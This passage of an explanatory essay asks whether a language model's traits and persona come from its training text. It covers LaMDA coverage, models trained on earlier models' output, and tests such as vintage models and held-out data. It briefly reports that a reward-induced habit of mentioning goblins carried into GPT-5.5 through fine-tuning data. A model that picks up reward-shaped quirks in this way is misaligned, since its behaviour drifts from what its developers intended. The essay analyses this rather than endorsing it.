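Once people have published such conversations, later models can learn from them. Stuff describes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google researcher who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. His claim made headlines, and every model trained on later web text may have learned from the coverage how a supposedly sentient chatbot talks. Marks and colleagues expect text about each generation of assistants to help shape the next generation's concept of an AI assistant. They suggest that if developers didn't shape an assistant's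 emotional language, it would mostly imitate emotional language in the pretraining text, especially that of earlier assistants.

Developers also reuse their models' output directly as training data. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, so a habit that began with a reward had become part of the training text. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

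Repeated sightings of a trait are harder to interpret when a model's training data includes articles about that trait in earlier models. The first spiritual conversations between Claudes can't have been copied from articles about such conversations, but a later model trained on those articles could be imitating what they describe.

Anyone describing the limits of a model's characters also has to specify which training text they mean. The manner of a modern chatbot was outside the range of talkie's pre-1931 corpus but is common on today's web. How far these limits can move when models are trained on model output depends on how models produce new characters. If they only recombine existing traits, this training changes which characters are probable but adds no new traits. If each generation instead exceeds the most extreme example in its data by 2%, the tenth will be about 22% beyond the original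 limit. People's reactions and rewards can also add material at every step. Training on model output can also narrow the range if most of the new text comes from one polite Assistant.

### Matching behaviour to text after the fact

Almost any behaviour of a language model will resemble some text in a large enough training corpus. Suppose a corpus contains ten billion documents, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of loosely resembling some odd reply. A search would find about 10,000 matches even if none of them had influenced the model. A match is almost certain whether or not the text caused the behaviour, so finding one is hardly evidence either way.

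Specific matches between a model's behaviour and its training documents are stronger evidence of where a trait came from than loose ones. A model is very unlikely to produce 742 Evergreen Terrace by chance, whereas gratitude could come from millions of documents or from a general habit of agreeing with people. Researchers could make looser matches more informative by describing the trait before they search, and by asking judges to compare the retrieved documents with others retrieved for unrelated behaviours, without telling them which are which.

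A trait would count against the view that the training text limits a model's characters only if that search failed to find it there. The trait would also have to be stable and affect the character's choices in new situations, because otherwise it might be a malfunction like the answer about 3 + 5. Finally, it would have to reappear just as often in a model trained without the documents closest to it, a kind of experiment that Vetter and colleagues say was beyond their budget.

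If the trait came back, a reward might still have caused it. In that case, the trait would refute the claim that pretraining text sets the limit, but not the broader claim that training as a whole does. A base model has had no such rewards, so finding the same trait in one would be a more serious problem for both claims.

Vintage models, which are trained on text from before chatbots existed, offer a cheaper partial test. If two copies of the vintage model talkie drifted from small talk to Sanskrit and silence in conversation with each other, web pages about chatbots would be very unlikely to be the cause. Researchers would still have to rule out the influence of 1920s spiritualists and theosophists, whose many writings could be in the training data.
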